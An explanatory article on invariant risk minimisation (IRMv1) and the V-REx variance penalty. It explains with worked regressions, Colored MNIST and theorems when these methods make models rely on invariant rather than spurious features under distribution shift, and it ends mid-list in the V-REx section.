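# When invariant risk minimisation and variance penalties learn invariant features under distribution shift

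## Spurious features, environments and invariance

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) and V-REx (2020) are methods for training machine-learning models on data from several sources, such as several countries, hospitals or years. A model trained to predict a label from an input uses whatever regularities its training data contain, and some of those regularities vanish when people use the model somewhere else. Researchers call such a change between training data and later data a distribution shift. IRM and V-REx address this problem by adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective. The penalty is computed by comparing the sources and is meant to steer the model away from regularities that differ between them.

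### Cows, camels and backgrounds

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In the training photographs, most cows stand in green pasture and most camels stand in desert. The classifier reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it effectively labels green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

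In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery and colleagues (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service, which identified cows in alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled cows by the sea. They also measured the effect with pictures from twenty camera traps. These are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger, so the background at each location hardly changes. Their classifier misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from locations it had been trained on and 41.04% of pictures from new locations.

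Ordinary training can produce such rules because shape predicts the label only imperfectly, so using the background as well lowers the training error, or because background colour is very easy to extract. But it can also produce them when shape fully determines the label and a simple classifier could use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) constructed such a case from handwritten digits in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They added a two-valued "background colour" to digit features that were rich enough to separate the two classes without it. The more strongly colour correlated with the label in training, the worse a linear classifier did on test data where the correlation was reversed. The paper traces this failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the training data, one geometric and one statistical.

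The problem persists in current models. Waterbirds is a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which mostly match the bird's habitat. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that a standard image network with ordinary training was 93.6% accurate overall and 74.9% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they removed the 240 mismatched pictures from the training set of 4,795, accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4%. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, without training it on the task. Instructed to ignore the background, it scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group.

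A model can have a low worst-group score without relying on backgrounds, since some birds may be harder to recognise. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models use the background. It compares the vector a model computes for a composite picture with the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the background alone. For the vision-language models CLIP and SigLIP 2, the two were close (cosine similarities of about 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), so the background remains a large component of the vectors these models pass to a classifier. Without further training, both models scored about 51% in their worst Waterbirds group and 72–75% on average.

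Cues other than backgrounds can also mislead models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading associations from real photographs, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that prompts the answer "rainy". All fifteen models they tested scored below chance on the original photographs, but this result is hard to interpret because the collection started from the errors of one model, GPT-4o. The results for OpenAI's o3, which was not used in the selection, are more informative. It scored 50% on synthetic pictures containing the misleading feature and 85% on ordinary questions.

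### Environments, risk and invariance

An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: ten countries, with each data point tagged by country, and successive blocks of time in an economic series. For animal photographs, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, suggest Ireland, where most cows stand on grass, and India, where many more stand in city streets. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example in which 80% of the cows in one environment appear in pasture and 90% in the other. Pooling and shuffling the two sets shows only that green goes with cow. Keeping them separate also shows that the strength of this association varies, while the relation between a cow's shape and the word "cow" does not.

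The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xₑ), Yₑ)],

where ℓ is a loss function such as the squared error. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average loss. The goal under distribution shift is more demanding. It is to keep down the worst-case risk, the maximum of Rₑ(f) over a set of environments that includes the training environments and many others nobody has observed: the remaining countries of the world, or the economy of future years.

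Minimising the largest risk among the training environments need not ensure low risk in new ones, as Arjovsky and colleagues showed. Under regularity conditions, any predictor that minimises the largest risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. The method is therefore in effect ERM with different weights, and if the background helps prediction in every training environment, using it lowers the average risk whatever the weights. Another approach is to guard against all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, object that a distance large enough to include a remote test environment also includes many shifts that will never occur, which makes the predictions too cautious.

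Invariance-based methods use the differences between training environments as a clue to which shifts to expect. A predictor can be split into a representation Φ, which maps the input to features, and a classifier w, which acts on those features. The pair is an invariant predictor if the same w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment. For the squared error and the usual classification loss, this holds exactly when the average label given the features, E[Yₑ | Φ(Xₑ) = h], is the same in all environments for every feature value h that they share. An invariant feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment considered. A spurious feature helps to predict the label in training, but its relation to the label changes across environments.

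Whether a feature is spurious or invariant depends on the set of environments. A feature may behave identically in two training countries and differently in a third. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this dependence on the training sample by considering all possible environments. They call a feature invariant if it is used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over that full set. This is a good definition of the target, but no one can compute it from training data alone.

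Dropping a spurious feature can also reduce accuracy. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of cows and camels whose backgrounds match the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background. This is the better choice if the match falls to 0% in a new environment, but the background would still help if the match stayed above 50%. The case for invariance therefore depends on how much we care about accuracy in environments where the background is misleading.

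### A regression with one stable fit

A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues makes all this calculable. It takes the form of structural equations, each of which states how a variable gets its value from its direct causes and some independent noise:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. An intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more of the equations and leaving the others unchanged. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict Y by least squares.

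The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1 for any σ², because Y is X1 plus noise unrelated to X1. For X2 alone, it is the covariance of X2 and Y divided by the variance of X2, which is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). The difference X2 − X1 equals the noise in Y plus the noise in X2, so a predictor that uses both features can estimate the part of Y that X1 misses. The best such predictor has coefficients 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2.

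| Features used | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.048, 0.952) | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Only the first regression is stable, but it is also by far the least accurate in training. Dropping X2 multiplies the error by 11 in one environment and by 21 in the other. The evidence against X2 is a small change in its coefficient, from 0.909 to 0.952. To remove X2, a penalty must weight this change heavily enough to outweigh the large gain in accuracy that X2 provides.

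ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the coefficients (0.0625, 0.9375), so it relies almost entirely on X2. If an intervention reverses the sign of Y in the last equation, so that X2 = −Y + noise, with σ² = 10, the mean squared error of the ERM predictor rises to about 74. Always predicting zero would give an error of 20, and predicting X1 still gives 10. Stronger interventions on X2 can make the ERM error arbitrarily large.

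The comparison makes sense only if something about Y stays the same under the interventions. Arjovsky and colleagues allow only interventions that create no causal loops, leave the mean of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the noise variance of Y within a finite range. Across all such environments, using X1 itself as the prediction of Y is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk stays finite.

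Shen and colleagues distinguish invariance of the label's conditional distribution, of its conditional mean and of the risk. Even this rule is invariant only in the second sense. Given X1, Y has the same mean in both training environments, but its spread differs, and the risk doubles from 10 to 20.

### Invariant causal prediction

Bühlmann traces the link between causes and stable predictions to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. If environments differ through interventions on variables other than Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this invariance to search for causes. Its method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), is the direct forerunner of IRM.

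ICP takes each subset of the input variables and tests, at significance level α, whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and residual distribution in all environments. It then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. With probability at least 1 − α, every variable it reports is a true cause. This is because the set of true causes passes its own test with that probability, and whenever it passes, every reported variable must belong to it.

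This protection against false causes does not ensure that ICP finds the true ones. With a single environment, the empty subset passes trivially, so the intersection is empty and ICP reports nothing. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Peters and colleagues proved that in linear Gaussian models all the causes are identifiable if, for example, each variable other than Y is intervened on separately in some environment and the intervention actually shifts that variable. A second environment that disturbs the noise of all these variables at once also suffices.

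Invariant subsets are also useful for prediction. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla and Schölkopf, 2015) describes a proof that predicting from such a subset is optimal when an adversary picks the test environment.

Three obstacles kept ICP from being a general training method. First, the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. A cleverer search is unlikely to avoid this difficulty, because Gu and colleagues have since shown that deciding whether any informative invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations, so no algorithm is fast on all instances unless P = NP. Second, ICP needs input variables that could themselves be causes. Individual pixels don't cause the label "cow", and the relevant variables, shape and background, are encoded in combinations of thousands of pixels. Third, ICP's requirement on the residuals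 is too strict for the regression above, where the residuals from X1 have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With enough data, ICP therefore rejects X1 along with every other subset. IRM also compares environments, but it learns the representation and requires only that a single classifier be optimal in all of them.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test of whether this works on images is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. They give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They print the digit in red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour for 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

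Because some labels are flipped, a classifier that reads every digit correctly is right about the label only 75% of the time in every environment. A rule that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments and 10% in the test environment. As in the regression, the spurious feature is the stronger predictor in every training environment, and its strength varies only a little. Kamath and colleagues reduce the problem to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. Each is a noisy copy of the label, but only the class bit has the same error rate in every environment.

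In this reduced form, X1 represents the digit and X2 the colour. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, penalises a predictor when rescaling its output would lower the risk in some environment, while V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments. The question is which conditions on the data, the objective and the training make a predictor trained with such a penalty rely on X1 and ignore X2.

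## Invariant risk minimisation and its practical form, IRMv1 (2019)

IRM turns the comparison of environments into a constraint on training. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve the following problem:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

Here w∘Φ is the complete predictor, which applies w to the features Φ(X). IRM minimises the total training risk, as ERM does, but only over invariant predictors. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Any change to Φ can change the best classifier in every environment.

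For the squared error, a short calculation shows why a shared optimal classifier amounts to equal average labels given the features. Among inputs with Φ(X) = h, the prediction w(h) has expected error

Var(Y | Φ(X) = h) + (w(h) − E[Y | Φ(X) = h])².

The classifier does not affect the first term, and the second is zero only when w(h) is the mean label at h. So the best classifier in an environment returns this conditional mean, and a single w can be best in two environments if and only if their conditional means agree at every h that occurs in both. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with probabilities in place of means. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the classification version as a conditional independence, Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), where E is the environment. This means that once the features are known, the environment gives no further information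 about the label.

In the regression with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, few linear representations meet the invariance constraint. One keeps X1 and has a total risk of 10 + 20 = 30. Another keeps nothing useful and always predicts zero, with a total risk of 20 + 40 = 60. IRM selects X1 because its risk is lower. The constraint alone would not rule out the zero predictor.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

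Solving the two-level problem directly would mean finding the best classifier in each environment again after every change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the hard constraint with a penalty,

Σₑ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ is the penalty strength. The difficulty is to choose a D that gradient descent can use.

For linear least squares, the optimal classifier in each environment is wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY], where Φ is short for the feature vector Φ(Xₑ). The squared distance ‖w − wₑ‖² is the obvious penalty, but it fails on the two-feature regression. Take the representation (X1, cX2), where c scales the spurious feature, and the classifier w = (1, 0), which uses only X1. At c = 0 this is the invariant predictor and the penalty is zero. At any nonzero c, the least-squares coefficient on cX2 offsets the scaling. For σ² = 10,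 the optimal classifier is then (0.091, 0.909/c), and the penalty is 0.826 · (1 + 1/c²). This penalty grows without bound as c approaches zero, so gradient descent pushes c away from zero, the correct value. For large c, the penalty falls towards 0.826. Arjovsky and colleagues put this limit at zero, but the first coefficient stays at 0.091 instead of 1. They also tried heavy regularisation of the least-squares fit, which did not remove the problem.

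The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying it away leaves the normal equations, the linear equations that an optimal least-squares classifier satisfies, and the penalty can measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ] w − E[ΦY]‖².

For the same representation and classifier, this equals c²σ⁴, or 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. It is smooth in c, has its minimum at c = 0, and is zero exactly when w is optimal among linear classifiers.

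If training adjusts both Φ and w, it can shrink the penalty towards zero without making the representation more invariant. Multiplying the features by a small number γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Fixing w prevents this. It loses no generality, because any invertible change to the features can be undone in the classifier, so w can be fixed at any non-zero value. Training then searches only for a representation on which this fixed w is optimal in every environment.

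The fixed classifier could even be (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores all features but the first. So a single feature is enough, with the number 1 as its classifier, and Φ becomes the whole predictor. If f = Φ(X) is its output, the normal-equation penalty is (E[f(f − Y)])². Apart from a constant factor, which λ can absorb, this is the squared derivative of the risk E[(wf − Y)²] with respect to w at w = 1. The derivative also exists for other losses, which gives the general form, IRMv1:

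minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²] over Φ.

The penalty is zero in an environment when multiplying the output by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk there. If the loss is convex in w, as the squared error and cross-entropy are, no other multiple does better. For a network with several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them. During training, the gradient is estimated from small batches, and squaring a noisy estimate would inflate the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty.

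The IRMv1 penalty can be small even for a predictor that is not invariant. In the regression, the ERM solution is 0.0625·X1 + 0.9375·X2. Multiplying its output by 0.985 minimises the risk in the first environment, and multiplying it by 1.008 minimises the risk in the second. The derivatives of the risk with respect to this multiplier, taken at 1, are 0.59 and −0.59, so their squares add up to 0.69. The invariant predictor, X1, has zero penalty, but its total risk is 30, compared with 1.9 for the ERM solution. The ERM solution therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective until λ exceeds about 41.

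### Which linear predictors have zero penalty

Fixing the classifier at a scalar looks like a drastic simplification, because the original problem allowed a representation with many features. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues justifies it for linear models. Let the predictor be vᵀX, where v is a vector of d coefficients, and let each risk Rₑ be a convex, differentiable function of v. Then v can be split into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal on it in all environments if and only if

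vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every e.

In words, the vector of coefficients must be orthogonal to the gradient of the risk in each environment.

The proof is mostly geometric. The directions of the input space that a matrix Φ maps to zero form its nullspace, and choosing a classifier on top of Φ amounts to choosing v from the subspace orthogonal to that nullspace. Such a v is optimal in environment e when no movement within the subspace lowers the risk, which means that the gradient ∇Rₑ(v) lies in the nullspace and is therefore orthogonal to v. Conversely, if v is orthogonal to the gradients in all environments, it is optimal in each of them for any Φ whose nullspace contains those gradients and is orthogonal to v. The single row vᵀ is one such matrix. Since vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) is also the derivative of the risk with respect to rescaling v, the linear predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty are exactly the linear invariant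 predictors.

For the squared error, each orthogonality condition is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin. The invariant predictors lie where the ellipsoids of all environments intersect. With m environments, the intersection generally has at least d − m dimensions and may consist of several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the null predictor. The penalised objective is therefore not convex, and Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result can depend on where training starts.

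In the two-feature regression, the ellipsoids are ellipses in the plane. Write the predictor as aX1 + bX2. Its penalty in an environment is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The bracket does not depend on the environment, so if the equation holds for two different values of σ², both the bracket and b² must be zero. Then b = 0, and a is either 0, which gives the null predictor, or 1, which gives the invariant predictor X1. X1 has the lower risk, so IRMv1 with a hard constraint solves the problem exactly.

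With a finite penalty, the coefficient on X2 shrinks only slowly as λ grows. The two ellipses almost coincide and touch only at the two solutions, so a predictor can be far from using X1 alone and still lie close to both ellipses. If a is chosen well, a coefficient of b on X2 adds only 0.8b⁴ to the total penalty, while for small b it reduces the risk by about 60b. When λ is large, the best compromise is b ≈ (18.75/λ)^(1/3). At λ = 100,000, the ratio that Arjovsky and colleagues use in their example code, the coefficient on X2 is still about 0.055. Reducing it tenfold requires a λ a thousand times larger.

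*A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021), a controlled study of the linear case, also found IRMv1 fragile. Small changes to the optimal regression could make it unstable enough to generalise worse than ERM in new environments. The study also reported problems with the scaling of the variables.

### From training environments to all environments

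The constraint covers only the training environments. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), which extends the original paper, separates two requirements for a guarantee in new environments. Suppose that the loss never exceeds C, that the expected training loss is at most δ at every feature value, and that the distribution of the label given the features differs by at most η in total variation distance between any two environments, including those never observed. Then the risk in any environment is at most δ + Cη. (Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Training data can establish a low δ, but a low η across unseen environments requires an assumption about how environments differ.

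Theorem 9 of the original paper supplies one for linear models. It assumes that

Y = Z1·γ + ε and X = S(Z1, Z2),

where Z1 contains the stable features, γ is a fixed vector of coefficients, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. Z2 may be correlated with both Z1 and ε in ways that change between environments, and this makes it a tempting but unreliable predictor. The learner observes neither Z1 nor Z2, only the d-dimensional mixture X. The matrix S that mixes them is the same everywhere, and some linear map must be able to recover Z1 from X. The theorem needs no Gaussian data, no causal graph and no particular type of intervention. It is in these respects more general than the identification results for ICP.

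The environments must also differ enough. Two random halves of one dataset would satisfy the equations but carry no information about what changes. Arjovsky and colleagues call the condition *linear general position* of degree r, where r is the rank of the representation, the number of independent directions it keeps. The condition has two parts:

- The number of training environments is greater than d − r + d/r.
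- For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XₑXₑᵀ]x − E[Xₑεₑ], one for each training environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

Under these conditions, a representation of rank r > 0 and a classifier satisfy the normal equations in all training environments if and only if the resulting predictor is invariant in all environments.

The vector in the second part is half the gradient of the squared-error risk at a predictor that differs by x from the correct one, the stable rule based on Z1. The condition therefore requires that, at every wrong predictor, the risk gradients of the training environments span more than d − r dimensions. As in Theorem 4, an invariant predictor needs a representation whose nullspace contains all those gradients. The nullspace of a rank-r matrix has only d − r dimensions, so no wrong predictor can be invariant.

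The count d − r + d/r comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. For m gradients in d dimensions to span only d − r dimensions, the vector x, which has d unknowns, must satisfy r(m − d + r) independent equations. The equations outnumber the unknowns when r(m − d + r) > d, which rearranges to m > d − r + d/r. Theorem 10 makes this argument rigorous by showing that, with that many environments, the sets of covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so a random choice would almost never violate it.

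With d = 20 input features, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 10 + 2 = 12 environments, so at least 13. Such a representation could keep ten stable features and drop ten spurious ones. A representation of rank 5 needs at least 20 environments, and one of rank 1 needs more than 19 + 20 = 39, so at least 40.

IRMv1 searches over representations of rank 1. A predictor may also have a decomposition with a higher-rank representation, for which fewer environments suffice, and Arjovsky and colleagues consider such high-rank decompositions the key to generalisation. But the penalty does not check whether one exists, so a guarantee that covers every non-zero predictor with zero penalty must require as many environments as the rank-1 case. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem for IRMv1 in this form, with more than 2d − 1 environments. *The Risks of Invariant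 Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a sharper bound on the number of environments for a classification model, based on the number of spurious features.

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their count of required environments is pessimistic, and the two-feature regression is an example. The rank-1 formula would require at least four environments, but two are enough. Changing σ² alone also never puts the environments in general position, however many there are, because the risk gradients in all environments are parallel at any predictor that uses only X1, whatever its coefficient. The exceptions to general position have measure zero, but this is limited reassurance because simple, structured changes are the kind that can fall among them, although the exception is harmless in this regression.

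### Twenty features and three environments

The experiments that accompanied the theorem used far fewer environments than it requires. Arjovsky and colleagues enlarged the regression so that X1 and X2 had ten dimensions each, with random Gaussian weights linking X1 to Y and Y to X2. They trained on three environments, with noise scales of 0.2, 2 and 5, and drew 1,000 samples. Three yes-or-no choices gave eight versions of the task:

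- The learner saw either the features themselves or a rotated mixture of them.
- A hidden ten-dimensional variable either did or did not influence X1, Y and X2. When it did, it broke the assumptions of Theorem 9 on purpose.
- The environment changed the noise in either Y or X2.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" scored each method by the squared error of its coefficients on the causal features and by the size of its coefficients on the others, which should be zero. It reports that IRMv1 gave the most accurate coefficients under all conditions and was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM in most cases. ICP rejected most variables as causes, so its non-causal coefficients were small but its errors on the causal ones were large.

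These experiments had 20 features and three environments, whereas the theorem would require 13 environments at rank 10 and 40 at rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that in many problems the conditional means cannot match in even two environments unless the representation has found the causal features. For the versions in which the noise in Y varies and no hidden variable interferes, the calculation with the ellipses gives a more specific reason. Everything scales with the environment except the noise in X2, which always has variance 1. The penalty is again zero only when σ² times a fixed expression, plus the sum of the squared coefficients on X2, equals zero. Two different values of σ² therefore force the coefficients on X2 to be zero, whatever the dimension of X2. Minimising the total risk then gives the right coefficients on X1. The success in these versions thus owes much to the design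 of the task, in which only one number changes between environments, and in a very convenient way. The argument does not extend to the versions where the noise in X2 varies instead, and there three environments leave many non-invariant predictors with zero penalty.

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), a team that included three of the four IRM authors, repeated the convenient version as one of the small diagnostic problems in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. They used five causal and five non-causal features, and three environments with 10,000 samples each. At test time they shuffled the non-causal features among the examples, so a predictor that relied on them would do worse. Their "oracle" is ERM trained on data in which those features were already shuffled.

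| Noise variance σ² | ERM | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

The numbers are mean squared errors, averaged over 50 repetitions. IRMv1 removed most but not all of the damage, and mixing the features by a random rotation had little effect on its error. When Aubin and colleagues added more non-causal features while keeping three environments, IRMv1 did not get worse on this task, as expected from the calculation above. But on their two classification problems, it did no better than ERM in the standard setting with three environments. A good result on the regression is therefore weak evidence that IRMv1 will work on other kinds of data.

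### Nonlinear models and what remained open

IRM was meant for images and other inputs that need nonlinear representations, and Arjovsky and colleagues reported that IRMv1 relied much less on colour than ERM did on Colored MNIST. However, they had no theorem for the nonlinear case. They hoped to show that each environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, as in the linear case, but they could not find a version of general position that provably holds almost everywhere.

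Arjovsky's thesis goes somewhat further, with a theorem for models with q parameters and p-dimensional features. More than q/p environments suffice if a nonlinear form of general position holds. Arjovsky calls this result "mostly illustrative" because nothing shows when that assumption holds. The number of environments can also be very large. For a network with a million parameters and 100 features, the theorem requires more than 10,000.

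Another theorem in the thesis shows how two environments could be enough for an arbitrarily flexible representation. The data resemble Colored MNIST, with a hidden discrete cause in place of the digit and a binary effect of the label in place of the colour. The input is any invertible function of the cause and the effect. For almost every pair of flip rates of the effect in the two environments, every representation that yields an invariant predictor in both discards the effect, and the most accurate of these recovers the cause. The proof relies on full invariance, which requires equal conditional means across environments at every feature value. IRMv1 uses a weaker test, checking only whether a rescaling would help, so the theorem supports the two-level problem more than the method used in practice.

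Arjovsky and colleagues were aware of this gap. If the average label is not zero, the null predictor has zero penalty even though it is not invariant, since the best constant prediction differs from zero. They expected the risk term to eliminate it, and to push Φ in general towards a representation on which the fixed classifier is the best of all classifiers, linear or not. They left open whether the two terms together would exclude all other non-invariant predictors, and counterexamples in 2021 showed that they do not.

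A stricter penalty would have to compare w with nonlinear classifiers too. Arjovsky explains why the gradient form does not extend to them. A zero gradient means that w is optimal when the classifier is linear and the loss is convex. But the risk of a nonlinear classifier is generally not convex in the classifier's parameters, so a zero gradient may only mark a saddle point, where the risk is flat but not at its minimum.

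A model can also be too simple for invariance to help. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example Y = X², where X is Gaussian with a variance that depends on the environment. X is the only cause of Y, and the relation between them is the same in every environment. But the only invariant linear rule without an intercept is to predict zero. For such cases they recommend lowering the penalty strength through cross-validation and falling back on ERM.

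Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, still defends the principle. The essay *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026) argues that a statement's truth shows in its invariance across sources and circumstances, not in its probability under one body of data. *The Invariance Principle*, Lopez-Paz's book of the same year, presents the IRM algorithms as the practical form of this idea. Lopez-Paz is more reserved about the algorithms and concedes that the empirical evidence for preferring IRM to ERM "was limited". The essay attributes this to the small amount of information in a single label, which leaves the stable mechanism badly underdetermined, and to the difficulty of the two-level problem, which made approximations like IRMv1 necessary. For language models, it proposes a method without a penalty, which involves asking a model the same question in several contexts, such as the perspectives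 of different medical specialists, and then having the model extract what the answers have in common.

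## Penalising the variance of risks: V-REx (2020)

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare a predictor's risks across environments, whereas IRMv1 tests the predictor in each environment separately. A predictor that relies on a changeable feature will usually do better in some environments than in others, so they train it to have the same risk in all of them. Researchers on algorithmic fairness had already proposed equal risk across groups of people as a goal in itself, but Krueger and colleagues use it to generalise to new environments.

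### From mixtures to extrapolated environments

Their starting point is robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case risk over a chosen set of possible environments. If the set contains all mixtures of the m training environments, the quantity to minimise is

max Σₑ qₑRₑ over weights q, with Σₑ qₑ = 1 and every qₑ ≥ 0.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest weighted average of the environments' risks, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The largest average puts all the weight on the environment with the largest risk. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this method can keep using the background in every photograph. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) lets the weights be negative, down to −k, but still requires them to sum to 1.

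Negative weights make sense because risk is linear in the data distribution. A weighted sum of risks is the risk under the same weighted sum of distributions, which can lie outside the range of the training data when some weights are negative. In Colored MNIST, for example, weights of 8 and −7 turn the colour-swap rates of the two training environments into 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the rate in the test environment. The test risk is therefore the risk in the 10% environment plus eight times the difference between the risks in the 20% and 10% environments. If that difference is zero, the predictor does as well in the test environment as in training.

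Some of these combinations are not possible environments. For example, swapping the two weights gives a rate of −60%. MM-REx also guards against these impossible cases, and its objective may be non-convex even when each separate risk is convex.

For any predictor, the worst weights are −k on every environment except the one with the largest risk. Substituting them gives

MM-REx objective = R_max + k · Σₑ (R_max − Rₑ),

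where R_max is the largest training risk. If the largest gap between two risks is ε, the objective is at least R_max + kε, which grows without bound as k increases. The objective of a predictor with equal risks doesn't change with k. In the limit, MM-REx therefore selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are all equal.

### The variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues found a second version simpler, more stable and more effective. V-REx adds the variance of the risks to the ordinary objective:

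minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, R_m(f)).

With penalty strength λ = 0, V-REx is ERM. An infinite λ again forces the risks to be equal, by a similar argument. If the largest gap between any two of the m finite risks is ε > 0, at least one risk lies ε/2 or more from their mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is at least ε²/(4m), and the penalty grows without bound as λ does.

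V-REx can raise the risk of the easiest environment on purpose. If Rₑ increases slightly while the other risks stay the same, the objective changes at the rate

1 + (2λ/m)(Rₑ − mean risk).

This rate is negative when Rₑ is more than m/(2λ) below the mean, and the objective then improves as predictions in that environment get worse. The reason for accepting worse predictions there is that a spurious feature may be making the environment easy.

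A regression similar to the earlier one shows the effect. Let X1 have variance 1, let Y be X1 plus noise of variance 1, and let X2 be Y plus noise whose variance is 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. If s is this last variance, the predictor aX1 + bX2 has risk

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² + s·b².

Only the last term differs between environments, so the risks are equal only if b = 0. Minimising the total risk then gives a = 1, the causal rule.

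| V-REx penalty strength λ | Coefficient on X2 | Risks in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.769 | 0.17 and 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.602 | 0.23 and 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.372 | 0.42 and 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.096 | 0.82 and 0.82 |
| infinite | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The variance of the risks is 0.01b⁴, which is tiny when b is small. For large λ, the coefficient on X2 is about (100/λ)^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a λ about a thousand times larger. The coefficient shrank at the same slow rate under IRMv1 in the earlier regression. The example also needs the noise in Y to be the same in both environments, because V-REx fails when label noise varies.

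On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues kept the IRM paper's settings and changed only the penalty. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 66.9% for IRMv1, 66.1% for MM-REx, 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for ERM. A model trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%. These results overstate how well the penalties work, because the settings had been tuned on the test environment.

Equal risks do not ensure that a classifier uses the digit. A classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69 in every environment. The digit rule has a lower cross-entropy, 0.56, but only the total-risk term favours it. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, tested this on Colored MNIST by training networks to equalise risks without also minimising them. The networks did not use the digit. They predicted the label that matched the colour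 at one stage of training and the opposite label at a later stage.

### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about predictors that satisfy the "REx principle", meaning that they have the lowest risk among all predictors with exactly equal risks. The first assumes the following:

- Every variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent Gaussian noise, and there are no causal loops.
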